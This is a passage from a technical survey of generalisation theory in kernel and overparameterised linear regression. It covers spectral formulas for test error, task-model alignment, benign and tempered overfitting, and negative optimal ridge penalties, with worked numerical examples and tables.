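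They also prove that the bound is sharp. For any training set and new inputs, some choice of labels brings the error arbitrarily close to the bound, so the norm growth and D alone cannot give a better guarantee. The bound does not rely on probability, but the norm growth depends on the new labels, and anyone who knows those can measure the test error directly. The theorem therefore explains why a model succeeded or failed on particular data, but predicting the result requires an assumption about future labels.

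### Classifiers trained with logistic loss

The bounds for wide networks and for minimum-norm interpolation assume squared error, while most classifiers train on a logistic loss. For a linear model on separable data, training with that loss leads to the maximum-margin direction. Raginsky and Recht show that if we leave out each training example in turn and classify it with the maximum-margin weights fitted to the rest, the share of mistakes is at most ρ²‖ŵ‖²/n, where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution on all n examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a version of this in 1974. The inequality holds for any separable dataset, and when the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, it gives a bound on expected test error.

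Since ‖ŵ‖² is at most yᵀK⁻¹y, well-aligned labels keep this bound small. For the 100 clustered examples, it guarantees a mistake on at most 11% of them when each is left out in turn, whereas the Rademacher calculation gave 0.66. The new bound is smaller because it shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

However, the guarantee applies to the maximum-margin solution, which gradient descent approaches very slowly. The network must also stay close to its linearised version throughout training, which is harder under this loss because the weights never stop growing.

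## Exact predictions of test error in kernel regression

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives a formula for the test error of kernel regression, averaged over training sets of a given size drawn from the same distribution. Kernel regression is ridge regression on the features that define a kernel, and with a ridge of zero it gives the minimum-norm solution. A bound on test error has to hold for every model in a class, so it usually overstates the error of the one model that training produces. The formula estimates that error directly. Unlike a valid bound, the estimate can be too low, so its usefulness depends on how well it agrees with experiments.

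### Eigenvectors of a sample and eigenfunctions of a population

A singular direction u_i lists one number per training example, so it has no entry for a new input. Its counterpart for the whole population is an eigenfunction φ_i, which gives a number for every possible input x and satisfies

average over x′ of k(x, x′)φ_i(x′) = λ_iφ_i(x),

where k(x, x′) is the similarity that K records for pairs of training examples. Each eigenfunction has a mean square of 1, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero.

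In this section, λ_i is the population eigenvalue, which σ_i²/n approaches as the training set grows. The target is the true relation between inputs and labels, f(x) = Σ c_iφ_i(x), and c_i now means one of its coefficients. The target's power along φ_i is c_i², and its total power Σ c_i² is the average of f² over the population.

Suppose the population consists of canaries, salmon, oaks and roses in equal numbers, with the features of the toy table. The function that separates animals from plants is then an eigenfunction. A sample of one canary and three roses has only two distinct rows, so K has only two eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, and neither can separate "is an animal" from "can fly". A larger sample gives good estimates of the eigenfunctions with large, well-separated eigenvalues, but can still give poor estimates of the others.

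### The formula

For n training examples, ridge r and label noise of variance s², Canatar and colleagues found

error = [Σ (κ/(κ + nλ_i))² c_i² + s²γ] / (1 − γ),

where κ = r + Σ κλ_i/(κ + nλ_i) and γ = Σ nλ_i²/(κ + nλ_i)².

The error is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free target on new inputs. Measuring against noisy labels instead adds s².

κ acts as an effective ridge. On average over training sets, the model recovers the fraction nλ_i/(κ + nλ_i) of each coefficient c_i. This is the fraction σ_i²/(σ_i² + r) from ridge regression, with nλ_i in place of σ_i² and κ in place of r. The model recovers half of a coefficient when λ_i = κ/n, so κ/n is the dividing line between large and small directions. When r is zero, the equation for κ makes the recovered fractions add up to n. Each training example therefore adds one to this sum, and the kernel's eigenvalues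 determine how the sum is divided among the eigenfunctions.

The first term in the numerator is the power that the average model misses, and the second is the error from label noise. The quantity γ is the sum of the squared recovered fractions, divided by n, so it lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when the model uses its n units to recover about n eigenfunctions almost completely. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for the variation between models trained on different training sets of the same size.

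Canatar and colleagues obtained the formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. They treated the regularised training loss as the energy of a physical system and the training set as random disorder in it. The calculation requires averaging a logarithm over all training sets, which is hard. The replica method instead averages whole-number powers of the quantity inside the logarithm and extrapolates to the power zero. The extrapolation is not rigorous, and Canatar and colleagues also approximated the features as Gaussian.

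Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, later proved that the formula is accurate at finite sample sizes, with explicit bounds on its error. The proof requires that the top eigenfunctions do not take extreme values too often, and that the part of K from the other eigenfunctions is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. An earlier proof by Cheng and Montanari covered a narrower class of features and only very smooth targets.

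### A worked example

Suppose a kernel has ten strong eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 weak ones with eigenvalue 0.01, and there are 100 training examples and no ridge. The equation for κ becomes 10/(κ + 100) + 10/(κ + 1) = 1, so κ = 10. Each group of eigenfunctions contributes 10/121 to γ, so γ = 20/121.

- If the target is noiseless and lies in the strong eigenfunctions, the model misses (10/110)² = 1/121 of its power on average. Dividing by 1 − γ = 101/121 gives an error of 1/101 of the power.
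- If the target lies in the weak eigenfunctions, the same calculation gives (10/11)²/(101/121) = 100/101.
- Label noise adds 20s²/101 in either case.

The model fits all 100 training labels for both targets, but its error on new inputs is 1% of the target's power for one and 99% for the other. It recovers 10/11 of each strong eigenfunction's coefficient and only 1/11 of each weak one's. Summed over all the eigenfunctions, these fractions total 100, the number of training examples, with about 9 coming from the strong eigenfunctions and 91 from the weak ones.

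The effective ridge comes from the weak eigenfunctions. Together they add about 10 to each diagonal entry of K, but typically only about 0.3 to each off-diagonal entry. A ridge of 10 would also add 10 to the diagonal, so the model fits the strong directions as if it had that ridge, although it has no explicit one.

The next table repeats the calculation for other training-set sizes, still with no ridge. The noise column gives the number that multiplies s².

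| Examples | κ | Error, strong target | Error, weak target | Noise factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.1 | 45% | 116% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.0% | 99% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

With 10 examples, the model's error on the weak target exceeds the 100% error of a model that always outputs 0. With 1,000 examples, the model learns both noiseless targets well, but the noise factor has risen to 100. There are only 1,010 eigenfunctions, so the model has to distort its predictions severely to fit 1,000 noisy labels. A ridge of 4.9 would reduce the noise factor to 0.35 but raise the error on the weak target to 34%. Overfitting is called benign, tempered or catastrophic depending on whether the kernel's noise factor vanishes, levels off or diverges as n grows.

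The formula is much less sensitive to small eigenvalues than Arora and colleagues' bound, which a badly aligned 1% of the labels could raise to 1.4. In the formula, a target component contributes at most c_i²/(1 − γ) to the error, however small its eigenvalue. With 100 examples in this kernel, a component with 1% of the target's power adds at most 1.2% to the error.

### Cumulative power

With the eigenfunctions in order of decreasing eigenvalue, Canatar and colleagues define the cumulative power C(ρ) as the share of the target's power in the first ρ of them:

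C(ρ) = (c_1² + … + c_ρ²) / Σ c_i².

They prove that if two noiseless targets share a kernel and a population, and one has a higher C(ρ) at every ρ, that target has lower error relative to its total power at every training-set size.

The proof uses only the formula. Without noise, the error divided by the total power is the average of (κ/(κ + nλ_i))²/(1 − γ) over directions i, weighted by each direction's share of the power. These terms depend on the kernel and on n, but not on the target, and they are smaller where λ_i is larger. If C(ρ) is higher at every ρ, weight moves from larger terms to smaller ones, so the average is lower. The result also holds with noise if the noise variance is the same fraction of the power for both targets.

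This is the most precise version of premises 2 and 3 so far, and it avoids some problems with single-number measures of alignment. In the clustered example, kernel-target alignment was low even though the labels were perfectly aligned, whereas the cumulative power C(ρ) reaches 1 at ρ = 10. Multiplying every feature by the same constant doesn't change C(ρ), and without a ridge it doesn't change the error either, because κ grows in proportion to the eigenvalues.

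The theorem does not rank targets whose curves cross. It also does not rank two kernels on the same target. Changing the kernel changes κ and γ as well as C(ρ), so a kernel with higher cumulative power can still predict worse.

### Tests on images

Canatar and colleagues first tested the formula on two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s, using the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. The measured errors closely followed the formula in both tasks, and the error fell faster for 0s and 1s. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both pairs of digits, so they could not explain the difference. Canatar and colleagues instead attribute it to C(ρ), which rose much faster for 0s and 1s. They call this explanation heuristic, and the theorem does not strictly apply because the two tasks use different images.

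They then compared all of MNIST with all of CIFAR-10, using a Gaussian kernel. Again the eigenvalues were similar, the cumulative power was very different, and the formula agreed with the measured errors on both datasets. Part of the cumulative power comes from the average label, as in the MNIST counts discussed earlier. With one output per class, ten balanced classes and labels of 0 and 1, the constant function accounts for a tenth of the power in both datasets, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

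With label noise of variance 0.5, the test error rose to a peak and then fell as the training set grew. Splitting the error into bias and variance showed that variance alone caused the peak, as in the table above.

The formula also applies to neural networks so wide that their kernel stays fixed. Canatar and colleagues trained networks with 50,000 hidden units on a linear target with 25 input dimensions. Regression with the neural tangent kernel matched the formula throughout. The trained networks matched it for smaller training sets but not for large ones, which Canatar and colleagues attribute to the networks' finite width.

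For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, kernels such as the Gaussian have eigenfunctions that can be grouped by polynomial degree, with about D of degree 1 and D²/2 of degree 2. With D = 100, kernel regression learns the linear part of a target after roughly 100 examples and the quadratic part after roughly 5,000. While it learns the linear part, the higher-degree part of the target acts like label noise, and the higher-degree eigenvalues act like a ridge.

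These tests show that the formula describes kernel regression on real images, but they are not forecasts, because Canatar and colleagues obtained λ_i and c_i by diagonalising the kernel on the whole dataset, including the test images and their labels. Anyone with that information could measure the test error directly. Misiakiewicz and Saeed's check has the same limitation. They estimated the eigenvalues and coefficients from 25,000 MNIST images, and their predictions matched the errors of three kernels without a ridge for training sets of 2 to 20,000 images.

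### Estimating the error from the training set

A related estimator needs only the training data. For a training set with kernel matrix K, generalised cross-validation estimates the squared error on new labels, noise included, as

n · Σ (u_iᵀy)²/(σ_i² + r)² ÷ [Σ 1/(σ_i² + r)]².

Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that, under the same conditions as for the formula, this estimate is close to the true test error for a range of ridge parameters, including zero.

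On the dataset of 100 clustered examples, the estimate is much closer to the true error than the Rademacher bound is. When labels are constant within each group, the estimate is 0.00015, the true squared error on a new member of a group is 0.00012, and the bound is 0.66. For coin-flip labels, the estimate averages 1.11, the true error averages 1.10, and the bound is about 6. For any kernel, the estimate for coin-flip labels averages at least 1, the error of a model that always outputs 0.

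Liu and colleagues dispute estimates of this kind, arguing that training error has little power to predict test error. For example, a kernel with 500 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere fits any labels almost exactly but predicts 0 for every new input. But their objection applies only to training error alone, and the expression above multiplies training error by a factor that depends on K and r. For this kernel, the factor cancels the small training error, and the estimate for ±1 labels is exactly 1, which is correct.

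Their experiments are a more serious challenge. They used eigenvectors of the kernel matrix as artificial labels and compared the measured test error with several estimates. Existing estimators, including this one, substantially underestimated the error for trailing eigenvectors. On FashionMNIST, a benchmark of clothing images, this estimator did not track the test error at all. Labels that lie entirely along one trailing eigenvector are an extreme case, so the failure matters most for tasks whose labels have a lot of power along trailing eigenvectors.

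In place of such estimates, Liu and colleagues derive a finite-sample bound that does not assume Gaussian features. They compare the actual kernel matrix with that of an ideal training set of the same size. The bound multiplies each label component |u_iᵀy| by a factor that grows with the difference between the two matrices. This factor is also larger if the component's eigenvalue is small or close to another eigenvalue.

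The bound depends on the gaps between eigenvalues because a small change in K can rotate an eigenvector a long way when a neighbouring eigenvalue is close. However, the bound can also be large when these rotations are harmless. In the worked example, ten eigenvalues are equal, so the gaps between them are zero and the bound is infinite, yet the error for targets along their eigenvectors is only 1%. Rotating those ten eigenvectors among themselves leaves the space they span unchanged, and the predictions depend on that space.

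Liu and colleagues also found that a larger ridge raised the error for most of their artificial labels and lowered it only for the trailing eigenvectors. Canatar and colleagues' formula gives the same pattern without noise. In the table, the weak target has an error of 116% with 10 examples, and a very large ridge would reduce it to 100% by shrinking every prediction towards 0. The same ridge would raise the strong target's error from 45% to 100%.

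### How many directions are worth fitting

The count k(0.1) uses an arbitrary threshold of 1% of the squared label length. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases the threshold on the noise instead. With n examples and noise variance s², the estimate of one coefficient has a variance of about s²/n. Keeping k directions therefore adds about k·s²/n to the error, and dropping the others adds the power in those directions. The paper defines the effective span dimension as the smallest k for which the power beyond the first k directions is at most k·s²/n.

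Suppose a target in the worked example has total power 1, with 0.9 spread evenly over the ten strong eigenfunctions and 0.1 evenly over the 1,000 weak ones, and the noise variance is 1. With 100 examples, s²/n is 0.01 and the effective span dimension is 10. With 10,000 examples, s²/n is 0.0001 and the effective span dimension is 505. It rises, even though the task and kernel are the same, because more data makes weaker directions worth fitting. By contrast, k(0.1) is 911 at both sample sizes.

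Huang and colleagues prove that the effective span dimension determines the difficulty of the task. No method can guarantee an error of smaller order than K·s²/n on all targets whose effective span dimension is at most K, and principal-component regression with the best cut-off achieves that order. They make no assumption about how fast the eigenvalues fall, so the result also applies to kernels that change in training.

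The theorem is for a simplified model in which each coefficient has its own independent noise. This model ignores the error that comes from seeing only some of the inputs, so without label noise it has no error on any target, whereas kernel regression with 100 examples has a 99% error on the weak target. Huang and colleagues handle real kernel regression separately, where this error adds to the variance.

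### Where the eigenfunctions come from

Diagonalising a kernel on a large dataset takes a lot of computation, and it doesn't explain why particular patterns are learned first. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, found an approximation that avoids the diagonalisation. For kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, such as the Gaussian kernel and the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks, the eigenfunctions are close to polynomials in the principal components of the inputs. The eigenvalue of each polynomial is roughly the product of the variances of the components in it, times a factor that depends on its degree.

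Suppose the kernel is a wide Gaussian and the first, second and hundredth principal components have variances of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001, in units of the squared kernel width. As a fraction of the constant function's eigenvalue, the eigenvalue is about 0.1 for the first component, 0.01 for its square, 0.005 for the product of the first two components and 0.001 for the hundredth component. The model therefore learns a curved dependence on the first component before a straight-line dependence on the hundredth. Jolliffe's cloud-base height, which depends on a low-variance component, would be hard to learn with such a kernel.

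Karkada and colleagues used only the covariance of the images and a polynomial fit to the labels to predict learning curves on ImageNet, on the house-number dataset SVHN and on CIFAR-5m, a much larger relative of CIFAR-10. Their approximation fails if the kernel is too narrow for the data. It also fails for kernels with a kink, such as the Laplace kernel, if the data have few effective dimensions. The predictions became less accurate from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data, because the simpler datasets are further from Gaussian.

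The architecture can also determine the order of the eigenfunctions. State space models process sequences such as audio or text, and many of them pass the input through a linear filter whose output at each step is a weighted sum of current and past inputs. *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models* (Chen and Chen, 2025) uses the filter's outputs as the features of a kernel. For long sequences with uncorrelated inputs, each eigenvalue of this kernel corresponds to a frequency and is proportional to the square of the factor by which the filter scales that frequency. A model whose filter passes mostly slow oscillations therefore needs many examples to learn a task that depends on fast ones.

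Chen and Chen use this to fit the kernel to the task before training. They compute the covariance between the inputs and the labels, find the frequencies where it is strongest, and set the filter's starting parameters so that it passes those frequencies most strongly. They leave the architecture, the loss and the later training unchanged. Their method improved test accuracy mainly when labelled examples were few and the default filter suited the task badly, and it did not always help after long training. We would expect this from the formula, since κ/n falls as n grows and the model eventually learns directions with smaller eigenvalues too.

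This is useful evidence for the role of alignment because the experiment changes the alignment directly without changing the task. However, the covariance detects only linear relations. For example, if the label depends on whether a sequence contains a strong oscillation at some frequency, and the oscillation can start at any point in its cycle, the positive and negative parts cancel and the covariance is zero. The theory also does not cover how later training changes the filter.

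### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the test error is nearly the same for almost every training set of a given size. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, constructed a simple task where this assumption fails. The inputs are single numbers, the label is the sign of the number, and the density of inputs falls to zero at the boundary in proportion to |x|^χ. They used a Laplace kernel with almost no ridge.

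For a very wide kernel, the model is correct everywhere except between the two training points closest to the boundary, where its output rises in a straight line from −1 to +1. The test error therefore depends on where those two points fall, and this randomness does not average out however large the training set is. The true error shrinks as 1/n for every χ. The formula gives the same rate if χ = 0, but n^(−4/3) if χ = 1. With 1,000 times as many examples, the true error falls 1,000-fold, while the formula for χ = 1 predicts a 10,000-fold reduction.

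A large enough ridge restores agreement between the predicted and true test error, because the model then averages over many points near the boundary. The required ridge shrinks as n^(−1/(d+χ)), where d is the number of input dimensions. Increasing d also restores agreement. With d = 10 and χ = 1, scaling arguments by Tomasini and colleagues give a true rate of n^(−0.182) and a predicted rate of n^(−0.183).

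They found signs of the same problem in CIFAR-10, with its ten classes grouped into two. With very little ridge, models trained on different samples disagreed strongly near the boundary, and a 100-fold larger training set only halved the disagreement. So even where the formula gives the correct average error on images, it does not describe how an individual model behaves near the boundary.

The remaining assumptions are that the kernel is fixed before training, the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same population, and the label noise has the same variance everywhere. The formula gives the squared error, which can be a poor guide to how often a classifier is wrong. For example, a model that outputs 0.3 times the correct ±1 label on every new example has a squared error of 0.49 but makes no mistakes.

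## Noisy labels fitted exactly

Real datasets contain wrong labels, and a model trained to interpolation fits those too. This is the hard case for the argument in three premises, because random noise is, on average, spread evenly across directions. If each label carries independent noise of variance s², fitting the noise takes an expected squared weight of s²/σ_i² along each v_i, so the directions with the smallest singular values need the largest weights.

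Large weights are not always harmful, though. In the worked example for the average-case formula, noise added 0.20s² to the error with 100 examples and 100s² with 1,000, although both models fitted every label. The difference depends on how much new examples vary along the directions used to fit the noise.

### Where the noise goes

Suppose new examples vary along each v_i as much as the training examples did, with a mean square of σ_i²/n. A squared weight of s²/σ_i² then adds s²/n to the error, and n directions together add s². More data would not reduce this total.

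The supposition fails when features greatly outnumber examples. Take d independent features of variance 1, with d much larger than n. Any two examples are almost at right angles, so K is close to d times the identity matrix and every σ_i² is about d. The training examples have a mean square of about d/n along v_i, which is large because v_i is a combination of those examples. A new example has a mean square of only 1 along v_i. The noise therefore adds about s²/d for each direction and s²n/d in total, which is 1% of the noise variance if d = 100n.

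A model with only such features would learn almost nothing, because it would also recover only a fraction n/d of the signal. It needs some strong features too. The kernel in the worked example had ten strong features of variance 1 and 1,000 weak ones with a total variance of 10. The next table keeps the 100 examples, the strong features and the total weak variance, but divides that variance among different numbers of weak features. The errors come from the average-case formula with no ridge.

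| Weak features | Error from noise | Error on a noiseless target in the strong features | Error on a noiseless target in the weak features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1s² | 0.13% | 11% |
| 200 | 1.0s² | 0.65% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.20s² | 1.0% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.098s² | 1.1% | 108% |
| 100,000 | 0.089s² | 1.1% | 109% |

With many weak features, about 90 of the 100 squared singular values are close to 10. Fitting the noise along the corresponding directions takes a squared weight of about 9s², regardless of the number N of weak features. Each weak feature has a variance of 10/N, so this weight adds only about 90s²/N to the error. The remaining 0.09s² comes from the ten strong features, which also fit some noise.

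Norm-based bounds miss this effect. With s = 1, the noise alone raises the main term of the Rademacher bound to about 2.7, even when the weak features add almost nothing to the true error. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) bounds the extra norm needed to fit noise. For the Euclidean norm, this bound is about s√(n/T), where T is the total variance of the weak features. Here that is 3.2s, and its square, 10s², is close to the 9s² above. The paper combines this norm bound with a sharper generalisation bound to prove that interpolation can be harmless.

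The last column shows the drawback of this protection. Weak directions absorb signal just as they absorb noise, so when the signal lies in them, the model fits the training labels but predicts almost nothing. Harmless interpolation therefore needs a signal in a few large directions and a long tail of small directions that do not matter for prediction.

### Two effective ranks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found which spectra allow this. They study the minimum-norm solution, w = ΦᵀK⁻¹y, and assume that the features have thin tails and are independent once rotated onto the principal directions. With population eigenvalues λ_i in decreasing order, they define two effective ranks for the tail beyond the kth direction:

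r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

Both ranks measure how many directions effectively share the variance of the tail. They equal N if the tail has N equal eigenvalues and are close to 1 if one eigenvalue dominates.

The rank r_k determines where the tail begins. When r_k is at least a constant times n, all the eigenvalues of the tail's part of K are within a constant factor of T = Σ_{i>k} λ_i. The tail then acts as a ridge of about T on the first k directions. Bartlett and colleagues call the smallest such k by the name k*, and prove that noise adds to the expected error, up to constant factors,

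s² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy labels. The other term follows from the implicit ridge. The noise gives tail feature j a weight equal to the sum over examples of noise times feature value, divided by T. That weight has variance ns²λ_j/T², and on a new example it multiplies a feature of variance λ_j. Adding up ns²λ_j²/T² over the tail gives s²n/R_{k*}. In the table above, k* = 10 and R_{k*} = N, so the two terms add to 0.20s² for 1,000 weak features and 0.11s² for 10,000, close to the table's 0.20s² and 0.098s².

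If k* is more than a certain fraction of n, noise adds at least a constant fraction of s² to the excess risk. Bartlett and colleagues call a spectrum benign if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r_0/n all tend to zero as n grows. The condition on r_0, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, keeps the implicit ridge too weak to shrink the signal much in the large directions. Signal along the tail is negligible in their theorem because the true weights have a fixed norm and the eigenvalues there are tiny.

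These conditions are hard to satisfy together, because the eigenvalues must fall slowly for R_{k*} to be large, yet their sum must stay small compared with n. For a fixed infinite spectrum, only a narrow range of decay rates satisfies both. Eigenvalues proportional to i^(−a) with a > 1 are never benign, while those proportional to 1/(i ln^b(i+1)) are benign if b > 1.

Overfitting can be benign under much broader conditions when the dimension is finite but grows with the sample size n. For example, if the eigenvalues fall exponentially and a little independent noise is added to each of d features, overfitting is benign when d grows faster than n and the total added variance grows more slowly than n but isn't exponentially small. This could describe a few strong patterns recorded by a very large number of slightly noisy sensors. Bartlett and colleagues note that the neural tangent kernel doesn't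 satisfy their independence assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover even very wide networks.

The result also depends on which norm the solution minimises. Gradient descent from zero minimises the sum of squared weights, and for d features of equal variance the noise then adds about s²/(d/n − 1) to the test error, or 0.01s² at d = 100n. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Pathak, 2026) gives a new proof that this added error falls only as s²/log(d/n) if the solution minimises the sum of absolute weights, which is about 0.2s² at d = 100n. However, that solution can recover a signal that depends on few features, while the sum-of-squares solution would miss 99% of it at this ratio.

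### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon et al., 2022) classifies training procedures by their test error on a fixed task as the number of training examples goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value. It is tempered if the error settles at a higher, finite value. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, for a classifier, reaches that of random guessing.

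In kernel regression without a ridge, if the eigenvalues fall as i^(−a), the test error on noisy labels tends to a·s², so overfitting adds (a − 1)s² to the unavoidable noise variance s². This follows from the average-case formula, in which the model recovers a fraction f_i = 1/(1 + (i/m)^a) of the i-th coefficient, with m set so that these fractions add up to n. Replacing sums with integrals and integrating by parts gives Σf_i² = (1 − 1/a)n. Then γ = Σf_i²/n = 1 − 1/a, so the noise factor γ/(1 − γ) is a − 1.

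On D-dimensional data, the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel and of the neural tangent kernels of ReLU networks fall as a power law with exponent (D + 1)/D, so these kernels' overfitting is tempered and adds s²/D to the test error. With ten-dimensional data, that is 10% of the noise variance. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall faster than any power, so its overfitting is catastrophic. Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel whose eigenvalues fall slowly enough for benign overfitting in a fixed dimension. Their derivation approximates the eigenfunctions as Gaussian, but in simulations with pure-noise labels, overfitting was tempered for the Laplace kernel and catastrophic for the Gaussian kernel, as predicted.

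*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) expresses the same classification using an effective rank, r_k. Overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to zero as k grows, tempered if it tends to a finite positive number, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For a power law, r_k is about k/(a − 1), so the ratio tends to a − 1, which is the noise factor.

Neural networks trained to interpolation also look tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and larger training sets did not bring it down to zero. Even a small ReLU network did not exactly learn a constant target of 1 when a few labels were wrong. The datasets were moderate in size, and the experiments did not measure the spectrum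 of the networks' kernels. The results do show that good performance on clean benchmarks does not mean that fitting noise is harmless.

### When alignment appears to hurt

Li and Sonthalia (*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, ICLR 2026) report cases where aligning the labels more closely with the large directions raises the error, contrary to what the table of weak features suggests. In their model, each input is the sum of a "spike", which is a random multiple of one fixed direction, and independent noise in each of d features. With the noise variance set to 1, let g be the variance of the spike and q = d/n. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus label noise of variance s². The true weight vector has length 1, and a share A of its squared length lies along the spike.

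When d and n are large and q is above 1, the minimum-norm solution has an error, not counting the noise in the test labels, of

(1 − 1/q) · [1 + A · (gq² − 2gq − g²)/(g + q)²] + s²/(q − 1).

Alignment lowers this error only if g > q(q − 2). Every spike meets this condition at q = 2, but at q = 10 the spike's variance g must exceed 80. Input noise alone produces sample variances of up to (1 + √q)², or about 17 at q = 10, so a spike with g = 50 would stand out clearly in the data, but aligning the weights with it would still raise the error. The table shows the case q = 10 without label noise.

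| Spike variance g | Error, weights at right angles to the spike | Error, weights along the spike | Variance of the labels, weights along the spike | Error as a share of that variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 2 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 9 | 28% |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 81 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1,001 | 0.01% |

Li and Sonthalia then let q go to infinity. If g stays fixed, the error for aligned weights tends to 1 + g, so overfitting is tempered. If g grows along with q, but more slowly than q², the error grows without limit. At g = q, for example, it is about q/4. If g grows as fast as q², overfitting is tempered again, and if g grows faster, the error tends to zero. As the spike gets stronger, overfitting therefore becomes catastrophic before it becomes benign. When the weights are at right angles to the spike, the error tends to 1 regardless of g.

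The calculation is correct, but it compares labels of different sizes. Because the weight vector has a fixed length, labels along the spike have variance 1 + g, while labels at right angles to it have variance 1. Dividing the aligned error by its label variance gives q(q − 1)/(g + q)², which always falls as the spike gets stronger. For weights at right angles, the share is (q − 1)/q, which is always larger. At g = q, the "catastrophic" model leaves about 25% of the label variance unexplained, and the "tempered" one leaves nearly all of it. This agrees with the theorem of Canatar and colleagues on cumulative power, which compares errors relative to total power. The absolute error is still the right measure if the harm from mistakes is measured in fixed units.

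The catastrophe comes from shrinkage, not from label noise, whose contribution, s²/(q − 1), vanishes as q grows. The other features act as a ridge penalty, so the model recovers only a fraction (1 + g)/(g + q) of the spike's coefficient, and the spike's large variance magnifies the effect of the missing part. If the spike is as strong as all the other features together (g = d), the shrinkage disappears and alignment helps for every q above 1.

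Alignment can also hurt when the labels depend on the two parts of the input with different coefficients, say b for the spike and 1 for the input noise. If the spike has variance d and the weights are perfectly aligned with it, the error, excluding label noise, is (b − 1)²q/(q − 1). A linear model cannot separate the two parts along the spike's direction, so the mismatch behaves like extra label noise of variance (b − 1)². With b = 4 and q = 2 the error is 18, of which no linear model could avoid 9, while weights at right angles to the spike give 0.5. In this setting alignment helps only if b is between 1/q and 2 − 1/q.

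Li and Sonthalia also trained three-layer ReLU networks on such data, with 500 examples and 750 input features. The networks did worse with aligned weights when the coefficient on the spike was large. For the smallest coefficient, 0.1, alignment hurt according to the paper's text but helped according to a figure caption. The experiment is therefore evidence that the effect of alignment depends on the coefficient, but not that the networks follow the theory in detail.

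### Why the best ridge can be negative

Li and Sonthalia added ridge penalties of several sizes to the case g = q, and the error still grew without limit. This is unsurprising if the model already shrinks the spike too much, since a ridge penalty shrinks it further. The remedy is a negative ridge, which reduces the shrinkage. This subtracts a constant from the diagonal of K before the model solves for its weights, and the constant must be smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of K.

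*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives a simple formula for the best ridge. Suppose that k strong features of variance 1 carry the signal, that P is the sum of their squared true weights, and that the weak features act as a ridge of T. Then

best ridge ≈ ks²/P − T.

The first term is the best total shrinkage for the strong features, and the weak features already supply T of it. The table applies this to the example with ten strong features, 100 examples and 100,000 weak features, where T = 10 and P = 1. It also gives the best ridge according to the average-case formula.

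| Noise variance s² | Best ridge, simple formula | Best ridge, average-case formula | Error with no ridge | Error with the best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −9.9 | −8.3 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | −9 | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 37% | 30% |

With little noise, the two columns differ because a negative ridge also enlarges the weights on the weak features, which increases the effect of the noise. An ordinary positive ridge would increase the error here, from 2.0% to 4.2% for a ridge of 10 at s² = 0.1.

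Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, found that on real datasets with far more features than examples, a positive ridge penalty sometimes gave no improvement over the minimum-norm solution, and the best penalty could be negative. They also proved that the best penalty is negative in a model with one spike when features greatly outnumber examples.

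Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for general spectra. They computed the exact error in the limit where d and n grow in proportion and differentiated it with respect to the ridge. In the notation used here, with β_i for the true weight along the ith principal direction, a slightly negative ridge beats no ridge if

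(κ/n) · Σ f_i(1 − f_i)(f_i − f̄)β_i² > s²f̄.

Here κ is the effective ridge, f_i is the fraction of the ith coefficient that the model recovers without an explicit ridge, and f̄ is the average of the f_i with weights f_i(1 − f_i). The left side is proportional to a covariance between f_i and β_i². Because f_i rises with the variance of the direction, the left side is positive if the true weights are larger along high-variance directions. The right side is how much extra shrinkage helps against noise. In the example with 100,000 weak features, the inequality holds for s² below about 0.9.

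This condition is stricter than premise 2. Labels tend to lie along the large directions even when the true weights are unrelated to the variances, as in Artemiou and Li's model. The left side of the inequality then averages zero, and the best ridge is positive whenever there is noise. A negative ridge requires the weights to increase with variance. If they decrease with variance, a positive ridge helps even without noise. With fewer features than examples, κ is zero without a ridge, so the inequality cannot hold. Wu and Xu prove that the best ridge is never negative in this case.

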